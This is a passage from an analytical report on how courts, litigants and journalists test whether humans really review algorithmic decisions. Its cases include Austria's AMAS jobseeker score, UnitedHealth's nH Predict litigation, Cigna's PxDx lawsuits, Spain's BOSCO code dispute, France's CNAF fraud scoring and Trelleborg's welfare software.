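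The CJEU ruled in February 2025 on what an explanation of an automated decision must contain, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of the agency's automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to the customer's data. A copy of the formula would not be enough, but an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result might be.

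An operator that cites trade secrets must now give the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which weighs the operator's interest in secrecy against the affected person's right to know.

An explanation of this kind could indirectly expose a nominal reviewer. If an agency tells a claimant that she would have passed with six more months of employment, and that nothing else mattered, there was little for a reviewer to contribute. If the agency then insists that a caseworker made up his own mind, she can ask what he considered that the formula did not. But she is still relying on the operator's own account, and she has a right to an explanation of the logic only if the decision was automated. Austria's supreme administrative court returned to the SCHUFA test in an access dispute in Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), so people there still have to argue about how strongly a decision depended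 on a score before they can see how the score worked.

### Austria's jobseeker score

The same Austrian court had already applied the SCHUFA test to a welfare agency, the public employment service (AMS). In 2016, AMS began work on a statistical model called AMAS, which was much like the Polish profiling tool. AMAS used ten items of data, including age, sex, health, care duties and previous jobs, to estimate a person's chance of working a certain number of days within a given period. It then placed the person in a group with high, medium or low chances.

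AMS planned to concentrate its support on the middle group. People in the lowest group could still use 90 to 95 per cent of its programmes but not expensive specialised training, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*. Counsellors had the final say. AMS ran a pilot from late 2018 and intended to make AMAS compulsory on 1 January 2021.

In August 2020 Austria's data protection authority banned AMAS unless AMS could show a suitable legal basis. The authority conceded that AMS's internal guidelines left the final decision to counsellors, but argued that the guidelines did not bind AMS and that counsellors might in some cases rely on the score alone. It added that counsellors might adopt the score as a matter of routine in shortened interviews.

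In December 2020 the Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban. It took the guidelines and training as sufficient reason to think that counsellors made the decisions. The court did not examine whether counsellors copied the score in practice, which it considered a separate question about how well AMS complied with its duties.

The supreme administrative court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof) overturned that judgment in *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), a fortnight after the SCHUFA ruling, which it had waited for. It held that a counsellor's final say did not prevent the score from being an automated decision, since the bank in SCHUFA had the final say too. It accepted that the training might show that counsellors did not rely exclusively on AMAS. But the score could still largely determine a person's group, and the lower court had made no findings on which other factors counsellors considered, how much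 weight those factors carried or how AMS intended counsellors to use the result. The lower court therefore had to hold a hearing to establish these facts.

Whether counsellors depended strongly on the score was therefore decisive. If they did, AMS would have needed a legal basis outside its own statute, because the supreme court found nothing there that would authorise an automated decision of this kind. The lower court had not looked for another basis.

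The Federal Administrative Court again ruled in favour of AMS on 1 September 2025. According to PPC Land, the court found that counsellors always interviewed the person before assessing their chances, and that they were permitted "or even obliged" to depart from the score when they disagreed with it. PPC Land also reports that the court called the counsellors' role substantive. These safeguards gave counsellors the chance to use their own judgement, but other records would be needed to show whether they did.

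| Safeguard | What it gave counsellors | What would show that they used it |
|---|---|---|
| AMAS could not overwrite a correction | A lasting way to disagree | The number of corrections in the pilot |
| An interview came first | Facts outside the score, such as debts or housing problems | Corrections that cite those facts, and the length of interviews |
| Each regional office had someone to check doubtful scores | Help in finding errors | The number of checks, and what they found |
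| AMS monitored corrections, so it could intervene if counsellors routinely accepted scores | A reason not to copy the score | Cases in which a manager intervened |

The last safeguard is the most interesting because it put pressure on counsellors who agreed with the score, whereas Poland's system put pressure on those who disagreed. Polish counsellors could also change a result, but they rarely did. PPC Land's account of the Austrian judgment gives no override figures, and if the court had none, it could not compare the two systems.

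The data protection authority cited expert reports that people tend to adopt an algorithm's recommendations. The court replied that there were "no indications" that AMS counsellors would treat the score as decisive, given their instructions and the monitoring. The lack of evidence therefore counted against the critics. To show otherwise, an outsider would need data on counsellors' corrections to the scores, which AMS would have held. The court was also partly making a prediction, because AMAS had never become compulsory. Counsellors who volunteer for a pilot may well be more attentive than a whole workforce in its third year of using the tool.

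Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) reports that the court did not allow an ordinary appeal, although the authority could still try an extraordinary one. An appeal would make little difference to jobseekers, because AMS does not plan to revive AMAS. Its head, Johannes Kopf, said too much time had passed, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. He added that the 2020 ban had forbidden AMS to store the data, so in autumn 2020 it had to delete everything connected with the project, which had cost about €2.5 million. The deletion probably included the pilot's record of corrections, which would have been the best evidence of how much counsellors relied on the score.

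## Lawsuits, compelled documents and sworn testimony

Austria's employment service had to delete its pilot data, but a company facing a lawsuit in a US federal court generally has to preserve relevant records. The people suing it can demand copies through discovery and question its staff under oath. But a case takes years, and the public never sees most of what the company hands over.

| Stage | What happens | What it can yield about human review |
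|---|---|---|
| Complaint | The people suing, called plaintiffs, set out what they say the company did | Letters, dates and the wording of the promise |
| Motion to dismiss | The company asks the judge to end the case, and the judge usually assumes that the alleged facts are true | A ruling on which promises a court will enforce |
| Discovery | Each side demands documents and written answers | Manuals, targets, emails, case files and logs |
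| Depositions | Lawyers question witnesses under oath before trial | Reviewers' own accounts of how they worked |
| Class certification | The judge decides whether a few plaintiffs can represent many people | Figures and expert analysis covering thousands of cases |
| Summary judgment or trial | A judge rules because the evidence leaves no real dispute, or a judge or jury settles the disputed facts | Findings |

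### A promise in the plan documents

Patients and relatives of patients filed *Lokken v. UnitedHealth* in Minnesota in November 2023. They allege that the company let nH Predict, naviHealth's tool for forecasting nursing-home stays, replace doctors' judgement. According to *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026), the insurer stopped paying after about 19 days for Gene Lokken, 14 for Glennette Kell, 10 for Carol Clemens and 8 for Darlene Buckner.

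Patients and their families know these dates firsthand, but not how the company chose them. The complaint also alleges that UnitedHealth disciplined or fired staff who deviated from the forecast, which the families could only have learned from other people.

In at least one instance, UnitedHealth's records appear to contradict the complaint. The plaintiffs allege that the company refused to authorise inpatient rehabilitation for Frank Perry. UnitedHealth says it approved the request, and gave the court a two-page "Medical Director Review Form" as evidence.

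Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims in February 2025 because the federal Medicare Act overrides the state laws they relied on. He kept two, for breach of contract and for breach of the implied duty to deal fairly under a contract. UnitedHealth's plan documents said that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions on the health care services you receive". Tunheim wrote that the question was whether the company "complied with its statement" when it allegedly used artificial intelligence. Shannon Elkins, the magistrate judge who handles disputes over evidence in the case, quoted this passage of his ruling in *Order* (Elkins, 2025).

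The narrower lawsuit is more useful than the original for testing a promise of human review. The court now has to determine only who decided that Lokken did not need a twentieth day of care, and how, rather than whether he needed it.

However, the promise specifies who makes decisions but not what they must read, so a doctor who signed a refusal without opening the file might arguably have "made" the decision. UnitedHealth says the issue is whether nH Predict made decisions in place of doctors. The plaintiffs say staff were not free to depart from its forecast, so a doctor's signature would not be enough. A court that adopted UnitedHealth's reading could accept nominal review as compliance.

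The plaintiffs also seek damages on the theory that members paid too much for plans that promised decisions by clinicians and did not deliver them. Under this theory, a patient could have a claim even if refusing coverage was medically correct.

In August 2026 UnitedHealth asked the court to let it add a defence under the filed-rate doctrine, which bars damages that would in effect replace a price approved by a regulator (UnitedHealth Group, *Defendants' Motion to Amend*, 2026). *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) argues that the request came far too late, and that the plaintiffs would need to find out what UnitedHealth had told Medicare about naviHealth and nH Predict, and what Medicare had approved. If the court allows the defence, the plaintiffs may therefore obtain the company's description of its review process to its regulator as evidence.

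### Eight patients or thousands

UnitedHealth asked the court in August 2025 to split discovery into two stages. The first would cover whether it had used nH Predict in place of doctors for the eight named plaintiffs. UnitedHealth would then ask for summary judgment, and the plaintiffs could investigate other people's cases only if their own claims survived.

Elkins refused in September. She reasoned that the plan would save time only if UnitedHealth won, and that otherwise the plaintiffs would have to go through discovery and summary judgment twice. She also expected endless arguments over whether a document concerned the eight plaintiffs or the wider group. UnitedHealth has since said that its proposal was not limited to the named plaintiffs' claims.

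The refusal mattered because eight files are poor evidence about a system. If doctors had ignored the medical records in one case in ten, there would still be a 43 per cent chance that none of the eight files was such a case. It is also impossible to tell from eight files whether refusals rose after the tool was introduced.

### What the March 2026 order opened

By early 2026 the two sides were still arguing over what UnitedHealth had to produce. The company's lawyers had searched the records of 16 people, mainly the doctors who had decided the plaintiffs' cases and the staff who trained reviewers. Messages like those STAT obtained, in which one coordinator complained to another that a doctor had ignored her, would turn up only if one of the 16 had received them.

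Elkins ruled on the remaining requests on 9 March and gave UnitedHealth 21 days to comply (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order*, 2026).

| Subject | What UnitedHealth had to produce | What Elkins refused | What the material could prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies and training | Papers since January 2017 on claims for nursing facilities, and papers discussing nH Predict | Papers on types of facility where the company does not use the tool, and on compliance with general medical standards | Whether instructions to reviewers changed when the tool arrived |
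| Design of nH Predict | Its goals and expected benefits, and the names of the people who developed it | Source code, data, rules and the medical guidelines behind it | Whether the company meant it to replace doctors' judgement |
| Purchase of naviHealth | Papers on handling claims for care after hospital, and on projected savings | General figures on revenue, profit and value | Whether the company expected to save money through shorter stays |
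| Investigations | Papers on government inquiries into AI tools used for these claims | Papers on internal investigations of other algorithms | What the company told officials about who decides |
| Staff incentives | Papers on evaluation, pay and discipline for care coordinators and medical directors, since November 2017 | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth staff | Whether disagreeing with the forecast had a cost |
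| AI review board | Its papers on nH Predict, and its members' names | Nothing | Whether anyone checked how staff used the forecast |
| Staff identities | Contact details for those who helped decide 300 patients' cases, and the names of staff who taught reviewers to use the tool | Names for all other patients' cases | Whom to question |

UnitedHealth had objected to producing any documents from before July 2019, when naviHealth began working for it. Elkins wanted the earlier documents so that the periods before and after naviHealth's arrival could be compared. The plaintiffs' lawyers, citing the Senate report, say the company refused 8.7 per cent of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2019. That is lower than the 2020 rate, so the later rise was not just a return to normal after an unusual pandemic year.

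UnitedHealth started using naviHealth's staff and software on the same date, so either could have caused a change after July 2019, and more documents will not fix this flaw in the comparison. Even a manual that changed sharply would show only what the company told reviewers to do.

Projected savings are evidence of motive. A forecast that the purchase would shorten the average stay by two days would mean that executives counted on that result before any doctor saw the patients. UnitedHealth says that seeking profit is ordinary business and that Congress wanted private plans to control costs. Both points are fair, and a company could plan to save money through careful reviews that stopped unnecessary care.

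The documents about incentives are probably the most relevant to whether reviewers could disagree. UnitedHealth argued that coordinators' targets were irrelevant because only doctors can refuse care. Elkins held that documents about coordinators were "directly relevant". Her ruling also covered the medical directors, for whom STAT had reported no equivalent of the 1 per cent target. UnitedHealth had already agreed to produce the criteria it used to evaluate doctors, and documents showing that their pay did not depend on how many requests they approved or refused.

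The personnel files may still not show why coordinators were dismissed. Julie Karger, a UnitedHealth human resources director, swore that they generally give no reason for a dismissal beyond a standard code such as "voluntary" or "involuntary", and that they leave out managers' notes. If naviHealth dismissed a coordinator for exceeding the forecast, the proof would more likely be in an email from her manager.

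The AI review board may have the most revealing documents, or it may have none. They could show how often doctors approved care beyond the forecast date, which would resemble an override rate. If the board never asked for that figure, the company's own body for overseeing AI tools did not check the safeguard UnitedHealth relies on in court. According to the plaintiffs, the company first said it had no "Responsible AI Board", and later acknowledged that the board existed under the name "Artificial Intelligence Review Board". A litigant who gets a flat denial should therefore ask again in broader terms, as should someone who gets a "not held" reply to a records request.

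Written answers need checking too. The plaintiffs say UnitedHealth first named four people who trained medical directors, then six, and confirmed two more only after the plaintiffs had found them themselves.

UnitedHealth said that thousands of employees had been involved, so Elkins limited the request for staff names to those who handled 300 patients' cases. The plaintiffs get the names, telephone numbers and last known addresses of these coordinators and doctors, and any former employees among them may be willing to talk. UnitedHealth had also offered the records of a random sample of patients, and says the plaintiffs never replied. Such a sample could be more useful than the names. If 60 of 300 randomly chosen files had no sign that a doctor had opened the therapist's notes, the share among all files would probably be between 15 and 25 per cent.

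### Who decides, according to UnitedHealth

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes the company's review process and attaches sworn declarations from managers. About 2,000 nurses, therapists and other clinicians at naviHealth handle requests and follow patients through their stays. They may approve care but not refuse it. When they can't tell whether care meets Medicare's criteria, they send the case to one of about 122 full-time-equivalent doctors, who examines the patient's clinical information and decides.

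Allysia Druga, naviHealth's vice-president of clinical operations, swore that the company does not use nH Predict or its reports to deny care. Coordinators use the forecast to plan a patient's discharge and to help choose when to review whether the patient still qualifies. She says the coordinator makes the final decision on those review dates.

Even on this account, the forecast affects the outcome. A patient whose first review is on day 16 can lose coverage that week, while a patient with the same injury whose first review is on day 25 gets nine more days before anyone reviews the case. This could happen even if the doctor were conscientious in both cases.

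The lawyers also claimed more than Druga did in the declaration. They wrote that naviHealth's doctors "have never relied on nH Predict in prior authorization reviews to deny care", and cited a paragraph of the declaration that does not contain that claim. In that paragraph, Druga stated that from 2019 staff ran an nH Predict report whenever they referred a request for nursing-home care to a doctor, and that naviHealth stopped this in May 2023.

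Druga does not say whether the doctors received or read the reports, and they may have ignored every one. But the forecast was evidently closer to the decision than "a guide" for families suggests. Several of the refusals in the lawsuit date from before May 2023 or shortly after.

The staffing figures suggest the calculation that embarrassed Cigna would not work here. If 122 doctors each work 2,000 hours a year, they can spend four minutes on each of 3.66 million cases. All Medicare Advantage insurers together refused about 3.2 million requests of every kind in 2023. The doctors have other duties, and their number may have been different then, but they almost certainly had time to open the files. The plaintiffs will therefore have to rely on what information the doctors had and how free they were to disagree.

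Sworn statements can also block requests for documents. Druga swore that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for inpatient rehabilitation units or long-term acute care hospitals. The plaintiffs had no evidence to the contrary, and Elkins refused their request for documents about those facilities. An outsider who suspects that a declaration is wrong needs a leaked document or a former employee's account that contradicts it before the court will order a search.

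### Questioning reviewers under oath

In a deposition, a lawyer can show a reviewer a document, ask what it means and follow up on an evasive answer. US rules also let plaintiffs require a company to send a representative prepared to answer for it on listed topics. In *Lokken*, the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) set a deadline of 28 September 2026 for requesting these company depositions and gave the parties until March 2027 to collect factual evidence.

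The best-known testimony about medical review comes from an older lawsuit that did not involve AI. Gillen Washington, who had an immune disorder, sued Aetna after it refused to pay for treatment. In a deposition, former Aetna medical director Jay Ken Iinuma said that he did not look at patients' medical records himself when deciding whether to approve care, and that he relied on information prepared by nurses. After CNN reported the testimony in February 2018, California's insurance commissioner opened an investigation. Iinuma later clarified that he had reviewed the relevant parts of the records that staff passed on to him.

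His original answer was very direct evidence about human review, because he was describing his own practice under oath. The clarification weakens it considerably. If he read pages that nurses had chosen, he had some of the patient's information, and whether he had enough depends on what the nurses left out. Debby Day's cases at Cigna show how much can be left out.

The episode also shows how much depends on the question. "Did you look at the records?" lets a witness explain afterwards what he understood by "records". Narrower questions leave less room:

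- Which pages of this patient's file did you open, and when?
- What in the file could have changed your mind?
- How many other cases did you decide that day?
- When did you last depart from what the nurse or the software recommended, and what happened to you afterwards?

A doctor who decides dozens of cases a day will probably not remember one from four years ago. Her answers about her usual practice may be honest but not apply to that patient. Lawyers therefore do better if they get the access logs before the deposition, so they can ask her, for example, why a file stayed open for eleven seconds.

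### The PxDx lawsuits

Patients have also sued Cigna over PxDx, the list of matching codes that let its doctors refuse claims in batches. In *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, filed in California in 2023, the plaintiffs claim in their *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) that Cigna guaranteed "thorough, individualized physician review". *Snyder v. Cigna*, a separate class action, concerns the same system. One of the lawsuits pointed to policies that said a medical director would decide questions of medical necessity, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials*. UnitedHealth made a very similar promise. Cigna called ProPublica's article "misleading and inflammatory" and said the lawsuits misunderstood how PxDx works and when the company uses it.

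The court ruled on Cigna's motion to dismiss the *Kisting-Leung* case on 31 March 2025. Six people were suing, mainly under ERISA, the federal law on employees' benefit plans. Cigna later summarised the outcome:

| Claim | Suzanne Kisting-Leung, Cristina Thornhill and Amanda Bredlow | Samantha Dababneh, Randall Rentsch and Abdulhussein Abbas |
|---|---|---|
| Payment of benefits owed under the plan (ERISA) | Dismissed | Dismissed |
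| Other court-ordered remedies (ERISA) | Dismissed | Survived |
| Unfair competition (California law) | Dismissed | Survived |

The judge dismissed every legal claim brought by three plaintiffs, including the woman the case is named after, apparently because Cigna offered evidence that PxDx had not handled their insurance claims. A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss does not normally consider evidence, but may do so when the company disputes that a plaintiff has standing, which requires an injury from the conduct at issue.

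If the patients who sued were mistaken, their mistake is understandable. A denial letter doesn't show how the doctor reached the decision, so patients have to sue on a suspicion that only the insurer's records can confirm.

The case shrank further when Abbas dropped out under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 12 August, leaving Dababneh and Rentsch. Factual depositions were due to finish by 30 September, but the two sides asked the court for more time in another *Joint Stipulation* (2026), dated 24 August.

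The lawsuits have so far added little to what the public knows about Cigna's doctors. Muney's remark that no doctor or nurse reviewed PxDx claims, the doctors' monthly totals and the average of 1.2 seconds all came from reporters. Testimony from the doctors who signed the batches could confirm or correct these reports and show whether they ever took a claim out of a batch to look at it.

### Speaking for 3 million people

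The cost of a single blood test is too small to justify a lawsuit, so cases like these make economic sense mainly as class actions. Patients have requested one over PxDx on behalf of 3 million people. In deciding whether to allow a class action, a judge considers, among other things, whether the members share a question that the court can answer for all of them at once.

Patients can more easily sue as a class when an insurer's reviewers do nothing at all than when they are careless now and then. If Cigna's doctors never opened any file, no patient's claim was reviewed, and the same evidence can serve everyone. If they opened some, each patient may need individual evidence, and the case may no longer work as a class action. Capacity calculations suit class actions because they describe the whole system. For example, Cigna's busiest doctor could have given four-minute reviews to at most 4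 per cent of cases, whichever patients those were.

Courts have refused to certify class actions in related cases. In 2023 a Connecticut judge denied certification in a benefits case involving Cigna and a contractor, CareCentrix, because the plaintiffs had not shown that they had enough in common, according to Mealey's *Connecticut Federal Judge Denies Class Certification In ERISA Suit Against Cigna* (2023). In March 2026 a judge in Minnesota, where *Lokken* is also pending, denied certification in a case against UMR, a UnitedHealth company, over HIV prevention coverage. Bloomberg Law's *UnitedHealth Unit Defeats Class Bid Over HIV Prevention Coverage* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs' expert had tried to identify class members from billing data, and that the judge did not find the method rigorous enough.

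That second ruling points to a difficulty for the *Lokken* plaintiffs. They want to represent members who lost benefits "due to" nH Predict, so they need a reliable way to identify the patients whose refusals the tool caused. They could compare each patient's last day of coverage with the forecast date. If coverage ended within a day of the forecast in 40 per cent of refusals, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

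UnitedHealth could reply that coordinators used the forecast to schedule their reviews, so refusals would cluster around the forecast date even if every doctor decided independently. A better test would compare patients who had similar medical needs and were reviewed on the same day of their stay, but had different forecasts. If the forecast still predicted refusals, the scheduling of reviews could not explain the pattern.

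### Secrecy, delay and settlement

By February 2026 UnitedHealth had produced more than 5,500 documents, totaling nearly 55,000 pages. The public has seen very few of them. Courts commonly issue protective orders, which let a company mark documents as confidential and stop the other side from publishing them. Documents filed with the court are easier to obtain, but a judge can seal those too.

UnitedHealth answered Frank Perry's allegation with a form that is one of the few documents in the case known to record a medical director's review of a named plaintiff. In their *Joint Motion to Continue Sealing* (2026), both sides asked the court to keep the whole form secret because it contains Perry's health information. That is a good reason, but it means outsiders cannot check how much a naviHealth doctor writes down when reviewing a case.

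Lawsuits can take years, and plaintiffs may die before they end. The *Lokken* plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to certify a class, and the case should be ready for trial in about December 2027, four years after it began. Many of the patients were old and ill when they lost coverage. In July 2026 the lawyers filed *Plaintiffs' Unopposed Motion for Substitution of Parties* (2026), asking that the executors of William Hull's estate take his place. By August estates were standing in for five of the eight original plaintiffs.

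Outsiders who follow these cases can easily mistake an allegation for a court finding. The claim that naviHealth dismissed coordinators for departing from the forecast is an allegation. The January 2022 presentation that the Senate subcommittee obtained is documentary evidence, but both sides can accept it as genuine and still disagree about what it meant. Only a judge or jury who has weighed the evidence can make a finding, and no court has yet found that naviHealth's doctors deferred to the forecast.

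Readers can mistake a judge's procedural ruling for a finding of fact. When Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to produce its older documents, she wrote that the Senate report had "confirmed" that refusals more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict. But she was deciding only whether the documents were relevant, and in the same order she postponed the question of whether UnitedHealth uses the tool to make coverage decisions. Tunheim also made no finding against UnitedHealth when he refused to dismiss the contract claims, because he did not test the allegations.

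The first real findings in *Lokken* could come after July 2027, when requests for summary judgment are due. The company can settle before then, as class-action defendants often do once a judge has approved a class and the possible damages have grown. Settlements usually include a payment and a denial of wrongdoing, and they often require the plaintiffs' lawyers to return or destroy confidential documents. The patients might be paid without anyone outside the case learning whether a doctor read their files.

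## Reading source code and system rules

In the Lokken case, the magistrate judge refused to make UnitedHealth hand over the source code of nH Predict. That ruling may not have hurt the plaintiffs much on the question of human review, because the code only determines how many days the tool forecasts for a patient. A different program, the workflow, moves a case from screen to screen, controls what a doctor can do with the forecast, and issues the final letter. An outsider testing a promise of review should ask for the workflow first.

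### When silence counts as approval

Suppose an agency promises that an officer checks every recommendation to stop a benefit. These invented lines could run its workflow:

```
if recommendation == "STOP":
    show_officer(name, claim_number, risk_score)
    wait(hours = 48)
    if officer_action == "REJECT" and reason != "":
        outcome = "PAY"
    else:
        outcome = "STOP"
    log(claim_number, outcome, decided_by = officer_id)
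```

The program waits 48 hours, whether or not anyone acts. If the officer is ill for three days, the payments in her queue stop without her review. A workflow that required a decision would hold each case until she entered one.

The "else" branch runs when an officer agreed, never opened the case, or rejected the recommendation but left the reason blank. In all three cases, the claimant loses their money. If the program kept paying until an officer confirmed the stop, a backlog would cost the agency money rather than the claimants.

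The officer sees only a name, a number and a score, so she has nothing else to base a decision on unless she looks the claimant up elsewhere. She can enter a different decision, so the agency could truthfully tell a reporter that its officers are free to overrule the software.

The last line would hinder an investigation the most. It records the officer as the person who decided, even if she was on holiday, and it doesn't record when she opened the case or whether she did anything. A claimant who obtained this log would see an officer's number beside the refusal and might conclude that someone had reviewed it.

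Real workflows are much longer, and outsiders often get something other than the code:

| Material | What it can settle | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow code | Whether a case can close without a person | It may depend on other programs |
| Specification | Which steps, screens and options the operator ordered | The programmers may have built something else |
| Settings | Waiting times, thresholds and who may reject | Staff can change them without touching the code |
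| Test cases | What the designers expected to happen to sample claimants | They cover only situations the designers thought of |
| Legal rules for using the system | What staff must do with its result | Staff may not follow them |

The 48 hours in the example would probably be stored as a setting, as EviCore's threshold apparently was, so someone who requests only the source code could miss it.

A working copy is even more useful, because an outsider can enter made-up claimants and compare their results. According to Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine*, the newsroom sent freedom of information requests in nine countries and received a mix of working models, source code and technical documentation. But a working copy of a scoring model doesn't show how a person acts on the score.

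### BOSCO and the electricity discount

Spain gives poorer households and some other groups, such as large families, a discount on their electricity. They apply to an electricity retailer, whose staff enter the applicant's details into BOSCO, software run by the energy ministry. BOSCO then shows the retailer whether the applicant meets the requirements.

A 2017 ministerial order, quoted in the Spanish Supreme Court's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), requires the retailer to follow BOSCO's result and pass it on to the applicant. BOSCO gives no reason when it finds an applicant ineligible. The person handling each application therefore has no decision to make.

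BOSCO sometimes can't complete the check. Under the order, the retailer must then reject the application and pass on the reason that BOSCO gives. A judge who heard the case in 2021, however, wrote that these applicants were asked for documents, that their entitlement was decided on that basis, and that these were not refusals. If he was right, someone did examine these cases. Settling this would require seeing the workflow or letters to applicants whom BOSCO could not check.

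In September 2018, Civio, a Spanish foundation that monitors public bodies, asked the ministry for BOSCO's specification, test results and source code. The dispute over the code lasted almost seven years.

| Who decided | Decision on the code | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry, 2018 | Refused, at first by not answering | Security, personal data and copyright; code is not "public information" |
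| Transparency Council, which hears complaints about refusals, February 2019 | Refused, but ordered release of the other documents | Copyright |
| Central administrative court, December 2021 | Refused | Copyright; attackers could exploit undiscovered flaws; an official body takes the decision, not the program |
| National High Court, April 2024 | Refused | Copyright and security |
| Supreme Court, September 2025 | Ordered release | Public interest in checking the program against the law |

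The ministry did release a functional analysis of what BOSCO does and a set of test cases. According to its *Towards transparency of automated decisions*, Civio reported errors in 2019 that had kept eligible people from getting the discount. It told the courts that BOSCO refused widows and required a form of consent from large families that the law did not. Civio found these errors without the code, which is some evidence that specifications and complaints can reveal a lot about a system. The 2021 judge thought the allegation baseless because the released documents showed how the system worked. The Supreme Court recorded the errors as Civio's claim and did not rule on them.

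They might have affected many people. Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019) reported that 1.1 million of 5.5 million potential beneficiaries received the discount. Civio also blamed the complicated application process and the lack of information about refusals, so it is unclear how much of the gap the software caused.

The Supreme Court accepted that copyright protects BOSCO's code, which Civio had conceded by then. But Spanish law requires a court to weigh that protection against the public interest in disclosure, and the judges found the state's interest in secrecy weak. Copyright mainly rewards creators and lets them recover their investment, whereas the state made BOSCO to carry out a public duty. Conditions such as a confidentiality undertaking could also reduce the risk of misuse.

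The judges answered the security argument in a similar way. The government's experts had said that disclosing any program's code makes its flaws more serious. The court reasoned that if this were enough to refuse disclosure, nobody could ever obtain source code. Outside scrutiny can also reveal flaws early, and Spain had published the code of its Covid contact-tracing app.

In favor of disclosure, the court gave weight to the fact that BOSCO doesn't give reasons for its decisions. An applicant who doesn't know why she was rejected can hardly argue that the program is wrong, and an automated mistake is repeated in every similar case. A description of how BOSCO works was not enough, because only the code would let Civio check exactly whether the program's instructions matched the law.

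The ruling should help people who want to know whether a public program applies the rules correctly. It was easier to tell whether a person made the decision, because the 2017 order already required retailers to follow the program's result. The Supreme Court noted that Spain's data protection authority had classed BOSCO in 2024 as an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. By the end of 2025 Civio still had not received the code, and it planned to enforce the ruling in 2026.

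### France's scoring code

France's family-benefits agency, CNAF, scores claimants to choose whose files its staff should check for errors and fraud. La Quadrature du Net (2022), a French digital rights group, asked for the algorithm because CNAF's published documents contained little or nothing about the variables and their weights. The group later published the source code, with a list of the variables and their weights.

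A member of parliament summarised how the program works in a written question published by the Assemblée nationale. The program gives each variable a coefficient between −0.81 and +0.89, adds up the coefficients that apply to a claimant and converts the total into a risk score between 0 and 1. If it uses the logistic function, as is standard, one characteristic with the highest coefficient would raise a score of 0.30 to about 0.51. Claimants can calculate such effects from the published code. According to the AI Incident Database, a 2014 version gave higher scores to single parents, especially recently divorced ones, and to disabled people receiving a particular benefit.

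The score matters because CNAF uses it to choose whom to check. CNAF's former director said in June 2022 that data mining had become the main source of files for checks, according to another question published by the Assemblée nationale. But the code covers only the selection of files, not the check itself, in which a member of staff examines the claimant's circumstances. Two offices could receive the same list, and one could spend an afternoon on each file while the other demanded repayment after glancing at a bank statement.

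The published code is consistent with CNAF's description of its algorithm as support for checks, so it is poor evidence that the human check did not take place. La Quadrature's main complaint was instead that the scoring discriminates. A careful inspector cannot undo that discrimination, and neither could officials at Britain's DWP.

CNAF (2026) reports that its model accounts for 26 per cent of the fraud it detects, against 30 per cent for a national anti-fraud unit. That figure leaves out the selected claimants who had done nothing wrong. The share of selected files that inspectors close without change, broken down by score, would be more useful. If inspectors cleared low-scoring and high-scoring files equally often, the score would be a poor guide to fraud. If they almost never cleared a file, that would be as ambiguous as a low override rate.

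### Trelleborg's 136,000 lines

AlgorithmWatch's *Central authorities slow to react as Sweden’s cities embrace automation of welfare* (2020) describes how the Swedish town of Trelleborg automated social assistance decisions but kept a role for caseworkers. A first-time applicant meets a caseworker and then reapplies every month. If she reapplies online, software compares her income and expenses with the previous month's and checks a database with data from seven agencies. If her situation has changed significantly, the software forwards the case to a caseworker. Otherwise it decides in less than a minute. The software handled about a third of reapplications.

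The municipality argued that everyone gets an individual assessment, since a person meets each new applicant and checks new circumstances. Whether that is true depends on how the software defines a "significant" change. It might forward a case to a person when rent rises by 5 per cent, or only when it rises by 50 per cent. A change that has no field on the form, such as a violent partner moving back in, could never trigger the rule.

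Simon Vinge, chief economist of a union that represents social workers, asked Trelleborg in June 2018 how the software made decisions. He complained to the parliamentary ombudsman in September 2019 and then received some screenshots and a flow chart, which he considered inadequate. The journalist Freddi Ramel asked for the code. Trelleborg argued that the code was not an official document and was a trade secret. The administrative court of appeal disagreed, and Ramel got the code.

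The code consisted of 136,000 lines of rules in 127 files, some of them apparently old and no longer in use. The rules relied on other software and on data that the town had not released. With a lot of work, the journalists could outline a decision tree, but they could not be certain what any rule did. Vinge said that having the code changed nothing. He was probably too pessimistic, since an outsider can use even a rough decision tree to work out what to ask the town. But a two-page specification of when the software must stop and call a caseworker would have been more useful to him than the code.

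Outsiders who can't get any code sometimes reconstruct the rules from the results. A woman who sued over an algorithm that assigned children to schools in Gothenburg, also in Sweden, did this with a list of actual placements. She wrote for FEPS, a European think tank, that the court had put the burden of proof on her and demanded hard evidence of the unlawful parts of the code, which she did not have. The Amsterdam court that heard the Uber drivers' case counted a lack of evidence against the operator.

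### Errors that nobody corrected

The Trelleborg files also contained the names and social security numbers of about 250 people, apparently residents who had been in contact with the town's welfare services. This data seems to have been there since 2017. Anyone who read the code carefully would have seen it, so probably nobody at the town had read the code before releasing it.

The same reasoning applies to reviewers. If an error that any reader of a case file would notice goes uncorrected in hundreds of files, perhaps nobody was reading them. The inference is stronger when the error is more obvious. Suppose an error affects 300 files, each read by a different person. If each reader had a 1 in 20 chance of noticing and reporting it, the chance that nobody reported it would be about one in 5 million. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance, the chance that nobody reported it would be 74 per cent,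 and the uncorrected error would be almost no evidence that the files went unread. Readers with the same training may also share a blind spot, which weakens the inference.

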